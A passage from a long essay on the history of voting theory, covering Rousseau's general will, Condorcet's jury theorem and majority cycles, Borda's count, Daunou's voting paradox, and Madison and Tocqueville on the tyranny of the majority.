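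Dobrescu turns this into a graph, with the citizens in order along the horizontal axis and each citizen's interest shown by the height of the curve. If two neighbours are a distance *dx* apart and their interests differ by *dy*, the line between them has length √(*dx*² + *dy*²). The lengths of these lines add up to the length of the curve. When people form a faction, they adopt the same interest, so *dy* becomes zero within the group and the curve is flat there. Two factions produce two flat stretches with one large jump between them.

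This reading accounts for two phrases that the other readings neglect, the "large number of small differences" and the "single difference" that remains when one faction dominates. It also explains why Rousseau objected to factions even when nobody bribes or threatens their members, since membership alone reduces the differences among them.

Dobrescu sets out three serious problems with this reading. First, Philonenko himself admitted that nothing is harder than finding how the integral could work in a real state. Second, the will of all is a sum of preferences, and it is unclear how to get from preferences to a sum of differences. Third, a vote divides citizens into a majority and a minority even if no factions existed beforehand, so voting seems to reduce the differences just as factions do. Dobrescu tries to solve these problems by deriving a formula for the general will and a procedure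 for applying it. Dobrescu's conference paper *Quatre approches épistémiques de la démocratie et la bonne algèbre de Rousseau* (2009) offers this reconstruction as a remedy for the weaknesses of theories that treat democratic decisions as a search for the correct answer.

Another difficulty is that the errors of approximation that cancel in Philonenko's account belong to the method of measuring the curve, while Rousseau removes pluses and minuses from the citizens' wills. The lengths in Dobrescu's graph are all positive, so none of them cancels another. Signed differences do not help either, because they add up to only the distance between the two extremes. If four citizens' interests lie at 1, 2, 4 and 7, for example, the differences between neighbours are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. Dobrescu's lengths and the sum of signed differences may each show how much a people's interests vary,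 but neither identifies a particular law. The infinitesimal reading fits Rousseau's vocabulary best, but it is the hardest to connect with the common interest.

### The outvoted citizen

In Book IV, Rousseau turns from private wills to the votes of an assembly. Its first chapter describes a state in decline, whose citizens put their private advantage first. Rousseau claims that even a man who sells his vote does not extinguish the general will in himself. He evades it by answering the wrong question, judging whether a measure benefits a particular man or party rather than whether it benefits the state.

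In the second chapter, *Voting*, Rousseau says that only the original social compact requires unanimity, and that after it the majority binds everyone else. He then takes up an objection that Locke's theory also faces. How can people who voted against a law be free when they have to obey it? Rousseau replies that the question is wrongly put, because the assembly asks citizens whether a proposal conforms to the general will, which is their own, and not whether they approve of it. For citizens who are outvoted, the result proves only "that I was mistaken". Had their opinion won, they would have achieved the opposite of what they really willed, and they would not have been free.

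In Brennan and Pettit's terms, such votes are judgements, so cancelling them could, at least in principle, cancel errors. The interests of the five farmers contain no errors to cancel.

Rousseau immediately adds the condition that "all the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority". If they do not, nobody is free, whichever side they take. The same chapter shows why a vote count cannot guarantee that this condition holds. Near-unanimity usually indicates that the general will is dominant, but a people in servitude also votes unanimously, out of fear or flattery. Rousseau retells Tacitus's story of the Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he would not know what each of them had said.

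Rousseau also leaves the size of the necessary majority open. The vote should come closer to unanimity on more serious questions, but the margin may be smaller on more urgent ones. When an assembly must decide at once, a majority of one should be enough.

### Does the vote make the general will or indicate it?

Readers of these chapters disagree about how the vote count relates to the general will. On a constitutive account, the result of a properly conducted vote is the general will, much as a winning bid is the price at an auction. On an evidential account, there is a fact about the common good before anybody votes, and the count indicates what it is. MacLean finds that the evidence for reading the general will as an intention to promote the common good comes mostly from Books I and II, and the evidence for reading it as a decision from the first two chapters of Book IV.

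Gopal Sreenivasan has given the constitutive account a precise form. His *What Is the General Will?* (2000) defines the general will as the totality of a community's unrescinded decisions when its deliberation meets certain constraints. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, lists four:

- The subject of deliberation is perfectly general.
- The conclusions apply equally to all citizens.
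- All citizens take part.
- They all think for themselves.

This gives Rousseau's "qualities of the general will" some definite content. But if each farmer thinks independently about his own fields, the farmers could meet all four conditions and still reject the drain by three to two. Hatch objects that the conditions do not guarantee a result that serves the common good, which Sreenivasan concedes. Hatch adds that Rousseau never presents the conditions as a list, and that he calls the general will indestructible even where private interests have captured the vote. If the general will were a constrained procedure, breaking the constraints should destroy or at least corrupt it.

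The outvoted citizen is another problem for the constitutive account. Rousseau says that if my opinion had prevailed, I would have acted against the general will. But Christopher Bertram, quoted by Canon, points out that winning the vote would have shown that my opinion agreed with the general will. If the count makes the general will, a different count would have made a different one, and before the vote there would have been no general will for me to be mistaken about.

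The evidential account better explains the word "mistaken" and a line in Book II, cited by Canon, in which Rousseau writes that we cannot be sure a private will conforms to the general will until the people have voted freely on it. But it does not explain why the minority must be wrong, when he admits in II.3 that a people can be deceived. Hatch notes that philosophers since at least Barry in 1965 have turned to Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a majority is likely to be right. Rousseau, however, claims that the vote proves the minority mistaken, which is stronger than the theorem supports. His condition that the majority must have the qualities of the general will does not solve the problem. If those qualities include being right, a majority that has them is right by definition, but the outvoted citizen cannot check whether it has them. If they include only public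 spirit and independent judgement, the majority can have them and still be wrong.

Rousseau's rule that serious questions need larger majorities makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a law needs a two-thirds majority and 60 of 100 citizens think it conforms to the general will. The law fails, and by his reasoning the 60 were mistaken because 40 disagreed. On the evidential account, a higher threshold is a sensible precaution against acting on weak evidence, but failing to reach it does not prove that the 60 were wrong. On the constitutive account, the community has simply not decided to adopt the law.

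Canon describes a similar division between formal and transcendent readings. On formal readings, the general will is right because of its procedures and its generality. Leo Strauss concluded from such a reading that "cannibalism is as just as its opposite" if the general will is the ultimate test of justice. Transcendent readings require a law to meet a standard independent of the vote. Judith Shklar takes that standard to be equality, and David Lay Williams takes it to be an eternal idea of justice.

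According to Canon, both sides overlook that Rousseau used "general will" for three things: the implicit will of a group, the will that an assembly declares, and each citizen's personal will for the common good. In the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Rousseau wrote only of the implicit will, which rulers could follow without an assembly by being just. In *The Social Contract*, the assembly declares the general will, but must derive it from the citizens' personal wills for the common good. Harming a citizen cannot be part of that good, so a vote for cannibalism would not express the general will.

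This explains how a vote could be both necessary and insufficient, and it fits the change between the two works. It is less convincing about error. Canon holds that Rousseau considered competent majorities infallible and that we follow them because no guide is more reliable. But the most reliable guide can still be wrong, so a citizen who defers to the majority has a reason to go along with it but no proof that their own view was mistaken.

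Hatch rejects the assumption that either the procedure or the common good must be more fundamental. On this view, a will is the ability to choose actions that fit some idea of what is good, which requires both the idea and a way of acting on it. The general will is an ability of this kind, and citizens share it in the strict sense that each can exercise it only with the others. The justices of the US Supreme Court share the ability to decide cases in this sense, but two people who can both whistle do not share an ability, because each can whistle alone. Citizens exercise their shared ability by voting, and the result counts as the general will only if they vote in accordance with a shared conception of the common good.

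This account has a clear advantage over purely evidential ones because it explains why Rousseau insisted that everyone take part. If the count were only evidence, a wise official who reliably identified the common good could replace it. Rousseau rules this out in Book II, writing that power can be transferred but will cannot. Hatch's account also explains how the general will can survive a corrupt vote, since people can keep a capacity they are not exercising properly. But the comparison with the Supreme Court does not fit Rousseau's claim about the outvoted citizen. A justice outvoted five to four can accept the ruling as the court's decision and still publish a dissent explaining why it is wrong, whereas Rousseau's citizen is supposed to conclude that he was mistaken.

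## Condorcet and Daunou, 1785–1803: voting on contradictory propositions

Rousseau wrote that losing a vote proves a citizen mistaken, but he never explained why the larger number should be right. The marquis de Condorcet looked for an explanation in the theory of probability. He was Permanent Secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, whose members voted on which candidates to recommend to the king for membership. According to Brian (2008), he began working on elections in the summer of 1784. In 1785 he published the *Essai*, a book of almost 500 pages that applies probability theory to majority decisions. Most of it concerns how far people can rely on the decisions of juries, legislatures and similar bodies, and only a small part covers elections with three or more candidates.

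### Why fifteen votes outweigh ten

Condorcet thought majority rule had begun as a way of keeping the peace, not of finding the truth. In a passage translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*, a history of early voting theory, he wrote that societies had adopted it because they needed to place authority "where the force was". This is close to the argument from strength that Stephen made a century later. But Condorcet thought the situation had changed now that representatives or officials made most decisions. He argued that those who control the public force have an interest in using it only to support decisions that conform to the truth, so they need voting rules that make such decisions likely.

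Condorcet gave his reason for counting votes in a 1788 essay, *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies*. He wrote that people follow the majority because they think a proposition that 15 people declare true is more probable than its contradictory, which only 10 declare true. Because the two propositions are contradictory, one group must be right and the other wrong.

How much more probable is the proposition with 15 votes? Let *v* be the probability that a voter is right and *e* = 1 − *v* the probability that a voter is wrong, and suppose that the voters make their errors independently. If the proposition is true, the probability of these 25 votes is *v*^15 × *e*^10. If it is false, the probability is *v*^10 × *e*^15. If nothing favoured either proposition before the vote, the probability that the 15 are right is therefore

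*v*^15 *e*^10 / (*v*^15 *e*^10 + *v*^10 *e*^15) = *v*^5 / (*v*^5 + *e*^5).

Ten votes on each side cancel, leaving the net vote of 5 as the exponent. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the probability that the 15 voters in the majority are right is 0.73. At 60% accuracy, it is 0.88. At 50%, it is one half, whatever the margin.

This is a much better argument for cancelling than Hobbes or Rousseau gave. A yes vote multiplies the odds that the proposition is true by *v*/*e*, and a no vote divides them by the same amount, so opposed votes cancel as evidence. The argument doesn't assume that they destroy each other or that the people have a single will, but it works only if the votes are judgements rather than preferences.

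The formula also gives a reason for treating a vote of 60 to 40 like a vote of 510 to 490. List (2004) explains in *On the significance of the absolute margin* that the probability that a majority is right depends on the jurors' accuracy and the difference in votes between the two sides, not on the size of the jury or the winning percentage. If each juror is right 55% of the time, a margin of 20 votes gives a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

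This equivalence holds only if we already know how accurate the voters are. A thousand voters who are each right 55% of the time would usually split about 550 to 450, and a result as close as 510 to 490 would be rare. Someone unsure of the voters' accuracy should take such a close result as a sign that their accuracy is nearer to 50%, and should trust the majority of 510 less than the majority of 60.

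For a majority of one, the formula reduces to *v*, so 501 votes against 500 are no more reliable than a single voter. Such a majority may be enough for an urgent decision, but it gives the 500 very little reason to think they were mistaken. On Condorcet's assumptions, being outvoted makes an error probable but never proves it, and how probable depends on the margin.

### The jury theorem

So far, the votes are known and the question is which side is right. One can also ask, before anybody votes, how often the majority will be right. Take an odd number of voters, *n*, so that there are no ties. The probability that *k* particular voters are right and all the others wrong is *v*^*k* × (1 − *v*)^(*n* − *k*), and there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose those *k* voters. The majority is right whenever *k* is at least (*n* + 1)/2, so the probability of a correct decision is

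P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *v*^*k* (1 − *v*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

If three voters each have a 0.55 probability of being right, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408. The majority is therefore right with probability of about 0.575, slightly better than a single voter. This gap is much wider in larger groups.

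| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.844 | 0.9992 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.156 | 0.0008 |

This is Condorcet's jury theorem. Owen, Grofman and Feld cite Duncan Black's 1958 work for the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if voters are independent and more often right than wrong, the probability of a correct majority decision increases with group size and approaches certainty as the group becomes infinitely large.

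The lecture slides *La pensée politique francophone* outline a simple proof of the first part. Suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They overturn a correct decision if the correct side leads by one and both vote wrongly, and they correct an incorrect decision if the incorrect side leads by one and both vote rightly. Leaving out the factors common to both cases, the probability of the first is proportional to *v* × *e*² and that of the second to *e* × *v*². The second is larger whenever *v* is greater than *e*, so adding the two voters makes a correct decision more likely. If *v* is less than *e*, adding them makes a correct decision less likely, which is why the bottom row of the table falls towards zero.

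If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is almost always right. A one-vote majority is right only 55% of the time, but such close votes are rare because the correct side wins by about 100 votes on average.

For most of his analysis, Barnett reports, Condorcet assumed that voters were equally enlightened, did not influence one another and voted in good faith. He drops these assumptions in a later part of the *Essai*, where, according to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, he considers voters of unequal accuracy, the influence of some members on others, bad faith, and the practice of counting relatives' votes as a single vote. Urken also stresses that Condorcet repeatedly ranked the enlightenment of voters above every feature of the voting procedure. The table helps explain this, since a rule that nearly guarantees the right answer when each voter is right 55%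 of the time nearly guarantees the wrong one at 45%.

Following the historian Keith Baker, Urken attributes to Condorcet the view that it is rational to accept the state's authority only if the community's judgement is more likely to be correct than one's own. This gives outvoted citizens a better answer than Rousseau's, because they can go on thinking they were right this time and still have a reason to defer in general. But an expert surrounded by poorly informed voters might have no such reason.

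### Splitting contrary opinions into pairs

The formula for 15 votes against 10 applies only when voters choose between two contradictory propositions, which they do not do in an election with three candidates. "A is the best candidate" and "B is the best candidate" are contraries, since both are false if C is best. Condorcet complained that ordinary elections let voters name only their favourite.

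Condorcet's solution was to ask each voter to rank the candidates and then to split the ranking into simple propositions. A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third affirms that A is better than B, that B is better than C and that A is better than C. Other voters may affirm the contradictory of any of these propositions, and the assembly adopts whichever of the two has more votes. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are contradictory in this scheme because Condorcet's rankings do not allow ties. If two candidates could be equally good, both propositions could be false.

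His first example has 60 voters, who rank the candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | C | B |
| 19 | B | C | A |
| 16 | C | B | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

In an ordinary election, A wins with 23 votes, ahead of B with 19 and C with 18. But when voters compare the candidates in pairs, 35 (19 + 16) judge B better than A, against 25. Majorities also judge C better than A, by 37 to 23, and better than B, by 41 to 19. These three majority judgements are consistent and give the ranking C, B, A, the reverse of the order by first-place votes.

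C, like the 40 km/h speed limit, is what writers now call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote. C does badly in the ordinary election because the 42 voters who put someone else first all put C second, and an ordinary ballot does not record second choices. Condorcet accepted the ordinary method only if the winner received more than half of the votes. A candidate with that many first places necessarily beats every rival in a pairwise vote.

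### Three majorities that contradict one another

Condorcet then kept the first places as they were and changed the rest of the rankings. The table also shows which of three propositions each group of voters affirms.

| Voters | Ranking | B better than C | C better than A | A better than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C | Yes | No | Yes |
| 17 | B, C, A | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | B, A, C | Yes | No | No |
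| 10 | C, A, B | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | C, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| Result | | 42–18 | 35–25 | 33–27 |

All three propositions have a majority, but they cannot all be true. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but 35 voters prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle. Whichever candidate the assembly elects, a majority prefers somebody else. An ordinary ballot would not reveal the cycle, because A, B and C would receive 23, 19 and 18 votes, as they did when C beat both A and B.

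No individual voter has contradicted himself. Guilbaud points out that three different majorities produced the three results, and nobody belongs to all of them. The 23 voters who rank A, B, C belong to the majorities for B over C and for A over B. The 17 belong to the majorities for B over C and for C over A, and the 10 to those for C over A and for A over B. The other ten voters belong to only one majority each. It is therefore a mistake to speak of what "the majority" thinks, as if the same people had won all three votes.

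According to Urken, Condorcet did not regard the cycle as a paradox. He was interested in it only because it could prevent an assembly from reaching a correct decision, and he took it as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain. He noted that it cannot arise if more than half of the voters rank one candidate first, or if each proposition must win by a margin of a third of the votes. Strictly, the margin must be more than a third. Each voter can affirm at most two of the three propositions in a cycle, so 60 voters can give them at most 120 votes. The three propositions therefore cannot all get more than 40 votes, which each would need to win by more than 20.

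### Condorcet's repair

Requiring such large majorities would avoid contradictions, but the assembly might then elect nobody. If it had to elect someone, Condorcet proposed that it take the propositions in order, from the largest majority down, and stop as soon as they determined a result. In the example, 42 of the 60 voters prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. These two propositions rank the candidates B, C, A. The assembly therefore drops the weakest proposition, that A is better than B, and elects B, even though 33 voters prefer A to B.

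Later in the *Essai*, Condorcet described the procedure differently. If the majority judgements are inconsistent, the assembly should delete the one with the smallest majority, then the next smallest, and so on. With three candidates, both descriptions give the same result. With four candidates there are six propositions, and the weakest may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Deleting it then loses information without resolving the contradiction. Barnett notes that Condorcet gave no examples to clarify what he meant. The nineteenth-century historian of mathematics Isaac Todhunter found the book's obscurity "without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works.

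The economist H. P. Young suggests, plausibly, that Condorcet was looking for the ranking most likely to be correct. On this reading, set out in *Condorcet's theory of voting*, the candidates have a true order from best to worst, voters sometimes misperceive it, and the rule should find the order that best explains their votes. The 60 voters make 180 pairwise judgements. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 104 of these (42 + 35 + 27), A, B, C agrees with 100, and no other ranking agrees with more than 94. So B, C, A is the most probable order, but if voters are right about each pair 55% of the time, it is only about 2.2 times as probable as A, B, C.

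If the votes are judgements, this repair makes sense. Three propositions that cannot all be true have each won a majority, so at least one majority is wrong, and the smallest is the first to suspect. If the votes express preferences, the argument fails, because the 33 voters who prefer A to B have made no mistake. Condorcet also argued that his rule does less injustice between candidates compared in pairs. Overruling 33 voters is perhaps less unfair than overruling 35 or 42, but the result is hard to describe as what the majority wants. Guilbaud concludes that every attempt to resolve a cycle is more or less arbitrary, and he also examined how often cycles arise.

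### Borda's count and the addition of ranks

Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and fellow member of the Academy, attacked the ordinary method before Condorcet did. He presented his ideas in 1770, and Condorcet, as the Academy's secretary, handled their publication in 1784. *On elections by ballot* gives an example with 21 voters in which A has 8 first places, B has 7 and C has 6, but the other 13 voters prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third.

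Borda also asked voters to rank the candidates, but he gave each place a number of points and added them up. With three candidates, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. In his example, one of A's eight supporters puts B second and the other seven put C second. All of B's supporters put C second, and all of C's put B second. A receives 37 points, B 42 and C 47, so C wins.

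Borda defended the equal steps between points by an argument from ignorance. If a voter places B between A and C, the ranking gives no reason to think B is nearer to one than to the other, so we should count A's superiority over B as equal to B's superiority over C. Because the voters are equal, a given place should also be worth the same on every ballot.

Borda showed that adding points is equivalent to adding up a candidate's votes in all the pairwise comparisons. His method therefore uses the same information as Condorcet's, but it counts the size of each majority, whereas Condorcet normally counted only which candidate won. In the cycle, B has a net vote of +24 against C and −6 against A, for a total of +18. A's total is −4 and C's is −14, so B wins, as under Condorcet's repair. Totals cannot form a cycle, though two candidates may tie.

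Guilbaud asks what such a sum of ranks can mean. One voter may think A and B almost equally good and C a disaster, while another sees a wide gap between A and B and hardly any between B and C. Both write A, B, C, and their ballots count the same. Not knowing the real distances is a reason not to favour one guess over another, but it does not turn ranks into measurements of merit.

Pierre Daunou, a historian and statesman, objected instead that under Borda's count the comparison between two candidates depends on how many competitors they have and how those competitors are ranked. He had initially supported the count, and on his recommendation the National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies, adopted it in 1795. Napoleon became a member under this system and asked for a review of it in March 1800. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Daunou carried out the review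 and changed his mind.

An example with five voters shows what he meant. Three rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, but B wins with 12 points (3 × 2 + 2 × 3) to A's 11 (3 × 3 + 2 × 1). If C withdraws, A beats B by three votes to two, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A's three supporters can also get their way by pretending to prefer C to B, which gives A 11 points, C 10 and B 9. When someone pointed out such manipulation, Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

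The same pattern of votes creates a difficulty for Condorcet, which also appears in the lecture slides. A beats B and C by one vote each, while B loses to A by one vote and beats C by five. We can estimate the probability that a candidate is the best by multiplying the probabilities that he is better than each rival. If voters are right 60% of the time, A is slightly ahead, at 0.36 to 0.35. If they are right only 51% of the time, B is ahead, at 0.27 to 0.26. Multiplying is a rough method, because the propositions are not independent, but comparing whole rankings gives the same order in both cases. A Condorcet winner is therefore not always the candidate most likely to be the best, which is a problem for anyone who counts votes to find the truth.

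### Daunou's hundred voters

Condorcet applied his method to all kinds of complicated decisions, not only elections. In the *Essai*, he recommended dividing such decisions into simple propositions and having every member vote on each one, rather than only on the final result. Daunou saw that this could go wrong even with only two propositions and yes-or-no votes.

He asked his readers to imagine an assembly that votes on a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from a major and a minor premise. For example, if every bridge over fifty years old needs repair (the major premise), and the town's bridge is over fifty years old (the minor premise), then the town's bridge needs repair. Daunou divided 100 voters into three groups.

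| Voters | Major premise | Minor premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Yes | No | No |
| 49 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | 51–49 | 51–49 | 2–98 |

The assembly adopts both premises and may then reject the conclusion by 98 votes to 2. Daunou was careful to write that it *may* do so, since someone who denies that the bridge is over fifty years old can still believe that it needs repair for another reason. But only two of the 100 voters accept both premises, so only those two are logically obliged to accept the conclusion.

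*La pensée politique francophone* quotes this passage in French without naming its source. It probably comes from Daunou's report for the Institute on elections by ballot, which he presented in July 1801 and published in 1803. Guilbaud cites a year IX paper by Daunou on elections, and year IX of the revolutionary calendar ran from September 1800 to September 1801, which includes the month he presented the report.

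The slides treat Condorcet's cycle as the same kind of problem. Of the 60 voters, 33 accept the premise "A is better than B" and 42 accept the premise "B is better than C", but only 23 accept both, and only 25 accept the conclusion that "A is better than C". In both cases, the majorities for the premises overlap too little to produce a majority for the conclusion.

The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson later described a case with more at stake. Twelve jurors try Pierre and Paul for the same theft. Four think both men guilty, three think only Pierre guilty and five think only Paul guilty. The jury therefore convicts Pierre by seven votes to five and Paul by nine to three. The law prescribes a heavier penalty if several people committed the theft together, but the jury votes eight to four that they did not. It has convicted two men of a theft that it also found no more than one person committed.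 Christian List and Philip Pettit have since proved a general theorem about such inconsistencies.

The jury theorem seems to favour voting on the premises. Suppose both premises are true and each of 1,001 voters is right about each premise 55% of the time, independently. A majority will almost certainly accept each premise, but a single voter accepts both only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). If voters accept the conclusion only when they accept both premises, a vote on the conclusion alone will almost certainly reject it, although it is true.

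Daunou's numbers are less favourable to this method because his majorities are small. At an accuracy of 55%, a vote of 51 to 49 gives each premise about a 0.60 probability of being true. If the two premises are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.36. An assembly could therefore be right to adopt each premise separately but wrong to act on both together. With 53 votes for each premise, the joint probability would rise to about 0.59.

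## Madison to Mill, 1787–1861: the tyranny of the majority

Condorcet's argument for majorities applies when voters judge honestly and are right more often than wrong. Some of his American contemporaries had watched majorities in state legislatures issue paper money and relieve debtors at their creditors' expense, and they doubted the honesty of majorities at least as much as their accuracy. Their complaint later became known as the tyranny of the majority, but people have used the phrase for several complaints that need different remedies.

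Suppose again that the town votes by 60 to 40 to raise its speed limit. One critic says that the 60 are wrong about the common good, because the higher limit will cause accidents and save hardly any time. Another says that the 60 are commuters voting for their own gain, since they save time while the 40, who live along the road, bear the danger. Now suppose the same 60 vote to make everyone attend their church. A critic can object that no majority has authority over the matter, however sincere and well informed it is.

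If the 60 are mistaken or selfish, their 20 surplus votes do not reveal what serves the town's common interest, so both complaints count against the claim that a majority reveals a general will. But someone who thinks a town may not vote on religion can accept that the vote shows what the town as a body wants, and deny only that the town may impose it. Rousseau left little room for this position, because although he granted in Book II of *The Social Contract* that citizens give up only the part of their liberty that matters to the community, he made the sovereign the sole judge of what matters.

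### Who first used the phrase

Nyirkos traces the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to John Adams, the future American president, in his *Defence of the Constitutions of Government of the United States of America*. The London publisher Dilly printed the third volume, which contains the phrase, in mid-January 1788, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 19*. Adams was attacking government by a single sovereign assembly in which one party holds most of the seats. He wanted a mixed government that divides power among several branches, a view Nyirkos considers basically traditional.

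Adams later saw the French National Convention as an example of the danger. He wrote to one of his children that "Uncontrouled Power, at the disposition of Uncontrouled Passions, is Tyranny" (Massachusetts Historical Society, *Adams Family Correspondence, volume 10*). The Convention's minority could not restrain its majority, and the majority feared that the minority would win over the people and replace it. On this account, a majority can become oppressive because it fears losing power.

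The idea of a tyranny of the majority is much older than the phrase. Nyirkos, in *The Tyranny of the Majority*, cites a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle describes a democracy whose poor majority becomes a monarch, "one person composed of many". Alexis de Tocqueville popularised the phrase in the 1830s, and some scholars have credited him with inventing it. Nyirkos disputes this, and Tóth finds his case convincing in *A többségi zsarnokság fogalomtörténete*, a review of Nyirkos's book on the subject.

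Tóth also reports that Nyirkos counted at least 288 possible meanings of "the tyranny of the majority". "The majority" may mean a majority or a plurality of the whole population, of those entitled to vote, of those who actually vote, or of their representatives. "Tyranny" may mean ruling for private interests, violating rights, or holding power without institutional safeguards.

### Madison's large republic

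James Madison wrote essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed federal constitution. In one of them, *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), he defined a faction as a number of citizens who share some passion or interest adverse to other citizens' rights or to the community's long-term interests, and he stated that a faction may be a majority. He wrote of "the superior force of an interested and over-bearing majority", but did not use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" in these essays.

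Madison saw two ways to remove the causes of faction. A government could abolish liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests. Rousseau admired Sparta for something close to this uniformity. Madison thought it was impossible to achieve, because people reason imperfectly, self-love influences their opinions, and their unequal abilities lead to unequal property. He called the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of factions.

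Madison's main complaint is that majorities act for private gain. Nobody may be a judge in his own cause, yet when a legislature considers a law on private debts, creditors and debtors both judge a case to which they are parties, and the larger group will probably win. Taxes offer an even greater temptation, since every shilling that the majority loads onto the minority is a shilling saved. Madison still accepted that majorities have some authority over debts and taxes, since someone has to decide these questions, and he wrote that the parties "are and must be themselves the judges".

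The majority can vote down a minority faction, though the faction can still obstruct the government. Madison put some hope in representation as a protection against a majority faction, because wiser representatives might refine the public's views. A large republic would have more good candidates for each seat, because a workable assembly does not grow in proportion to the population. If one citizen in a hundred is fit for office, a republic of 10,000 citizens with 50 seats has two fit people per seat, while a republic of a million with 200 seats has fifty. Madison admitted that representation can have the opposite effect if corrupt or factious men win the seats and betray the people.

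Madison relied more on the republic's size. "Extend the sphere", he wrote, and the republic will take in a greater variety of parties and interests. If 60 people in a town of 100 are debtors who want to cancel all debts, they win the vote by 60 to 40. If the town joins four others of the same size, each with only 30 such debtors, the proposal loses by 320 votes to 180. Even where most citizens shared an unjust aim, Madison expected distance and mutual distrust to make it harder for them to discover their strength and act together.

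Madison's support for many factions resembles Rousseau's second-best arrangement, in which a state that cannot avoid factions should have many equal ones. But Rousseau wanted many factions so that the vote would preserve more of the differences among citizens. Madison wanted them to keep any single interest from having a majority, so they did not need to be equal. He also welcomed a large territory and elected representatives, while Rousseau preferred small states and held that no one can represent another's will.

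Madison came closest to Rousseau in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. He argued that in a republic as large and varied as the United States, a majority coalition could seldom form except on principles of "justice and the general good". If so, majority support for a proposal in such a republic is evidence that it serves the common good, because selfish proposals rarely attract enough different groups to form a majority.

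A variety of interests is not enough to make an unjust majority unlikely. Suppose a republic has nine interests of equal size. Any five can agree to tax the other four and share the proceeds, and there are 126 ways to choose the five. Large numbers prevent such bargains only if bargaining is difficult, and organised parties make it easier. Madison argued that people with unjust aims distrust one another. But he also held that self-love shapes opinion, so the members of a selfish majority may sincerely think their aims are just, and so feel no such distrust.

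The union makes the 40 creditors in the first town safer, but it can also expose other groups. If the town's majority belongs to a religion that is rare elsewhere, it becomes a minority in the larger republic. Madison relied on there being many sects to prevent any one of them from dominating, and on the division of power between the states and the federal government and among the branches of each. He rejected a hereditary or self-appointed ruler independent of the majority, because such a ruler might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

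### Tocqueville on law and thought

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate, travelled through the United States in 1831 and 1832 and published the first volume of *Democracy in America* in 1835. Nyirkos regards his account of majority tyranny as the first that deserves to be called a theory, and contrasts its attention to society and culture with the Federalists' more technical argument.

In chapter 7 of the volume's second part, Tocqueville begins with the majority's legal power. Short terms of office made state legislators dependent on their voters, and the other institutions offered the majority little resistance. He asks where an American who suffers an injustice can turn. Public opinion is the majority's opinion, the legislature obeys the majority, and the executive serves it. The police are "the majority under arms", a jury is the majority with the right to give verdicts, and in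 some states the voters elect even the judges.

Tocqueville describes two cases in his footnotes. In 1812, a Baltimore crowd attacked a newspaper that opposed the war with Britain. The militia did not respond to the call for help, and the authorities jailed the journalists to protect them. The crowd broke into the jail, killed one journalist and left others for dead, and a jury then acquitted the accused. In Pennsylvania, free Black men had the legal right to vote but stayed away from the polls because they feared mistreatment. In both cases the law was on the minority's side, but the majority would not enforce it.

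Tocqueville compared the majority to an individual whose opinions and interests oppose those of another individual, the minority. He argued that if one person can abuse unlimited power, so can a majority. He accepted that all political power originates in the will of the majority, but he denied that this gives a majority the authority to do whatever it likes. He held that justice is a law made by the majority of mankind, and that a nation is like a jury that has to apply it. The comparison with a jury is apt, but the "majority of mankind" is a figure of speech, since nobody has counted its votes, and the limit on national majorities has to come from justice itself.

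Tocqueville also believed that the majority had power over thought. An American writer could say what he liked within the limits of accepted opinion. If he went beyond them, the public shunned him and his political career ended, though he did not face prison. People who privately agreed with him kept quiet. Tóth describes this pressure as mainly psychological and notes Tocqueville's suggestion that defying a majority may take more heroism than defying a king.

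Such pressure makes the majority more likely to be wrong about the common good and makes the vote misleading as evidence. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters sincerely support a proposal and 45 oppose it. If ten opponents vote with the majority to avoid trouble, the result is 65 to 35, and the net vote rises from 10 to 30. If each voter is right 55% of the time, Condorcet's formula would then raise the probability that the majority is right from 0.88 to 0.998, although nobody has learned anything. A secret ballot would help people who conceal their opinions, but not people who have never heard the other side.

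Chapter 8 describes what moderated the danger. The federal government and the states made laws centrally but left much of the administration to towns and counties, which could slow or divert what the majority wanted. Lawyers were attached to legal forms, and jury service taught citizens to judge fairly. These remedies are uneven. Madison thought that majorities could oppress most easily in small communities, so strong local government may only move the problem to towns and counties. The Baltimore jury shows how little a jury can do when it shares the majority's passions.

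Tocqueville claimed that Americans had no reliable safeguard against a tyrannical majority, not that their majorities were often tyrannical. *Democracy in America* also describes a much harsher tyranny. Political Science Now's *Tocqueville for the Holidays* points out that the book's longest chapter deals with the treatment of enslaved people and Native Americans. Hardly any of them could vote, so even a perfect method of counting votes would have left out their wills.

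### Calhoun's veto

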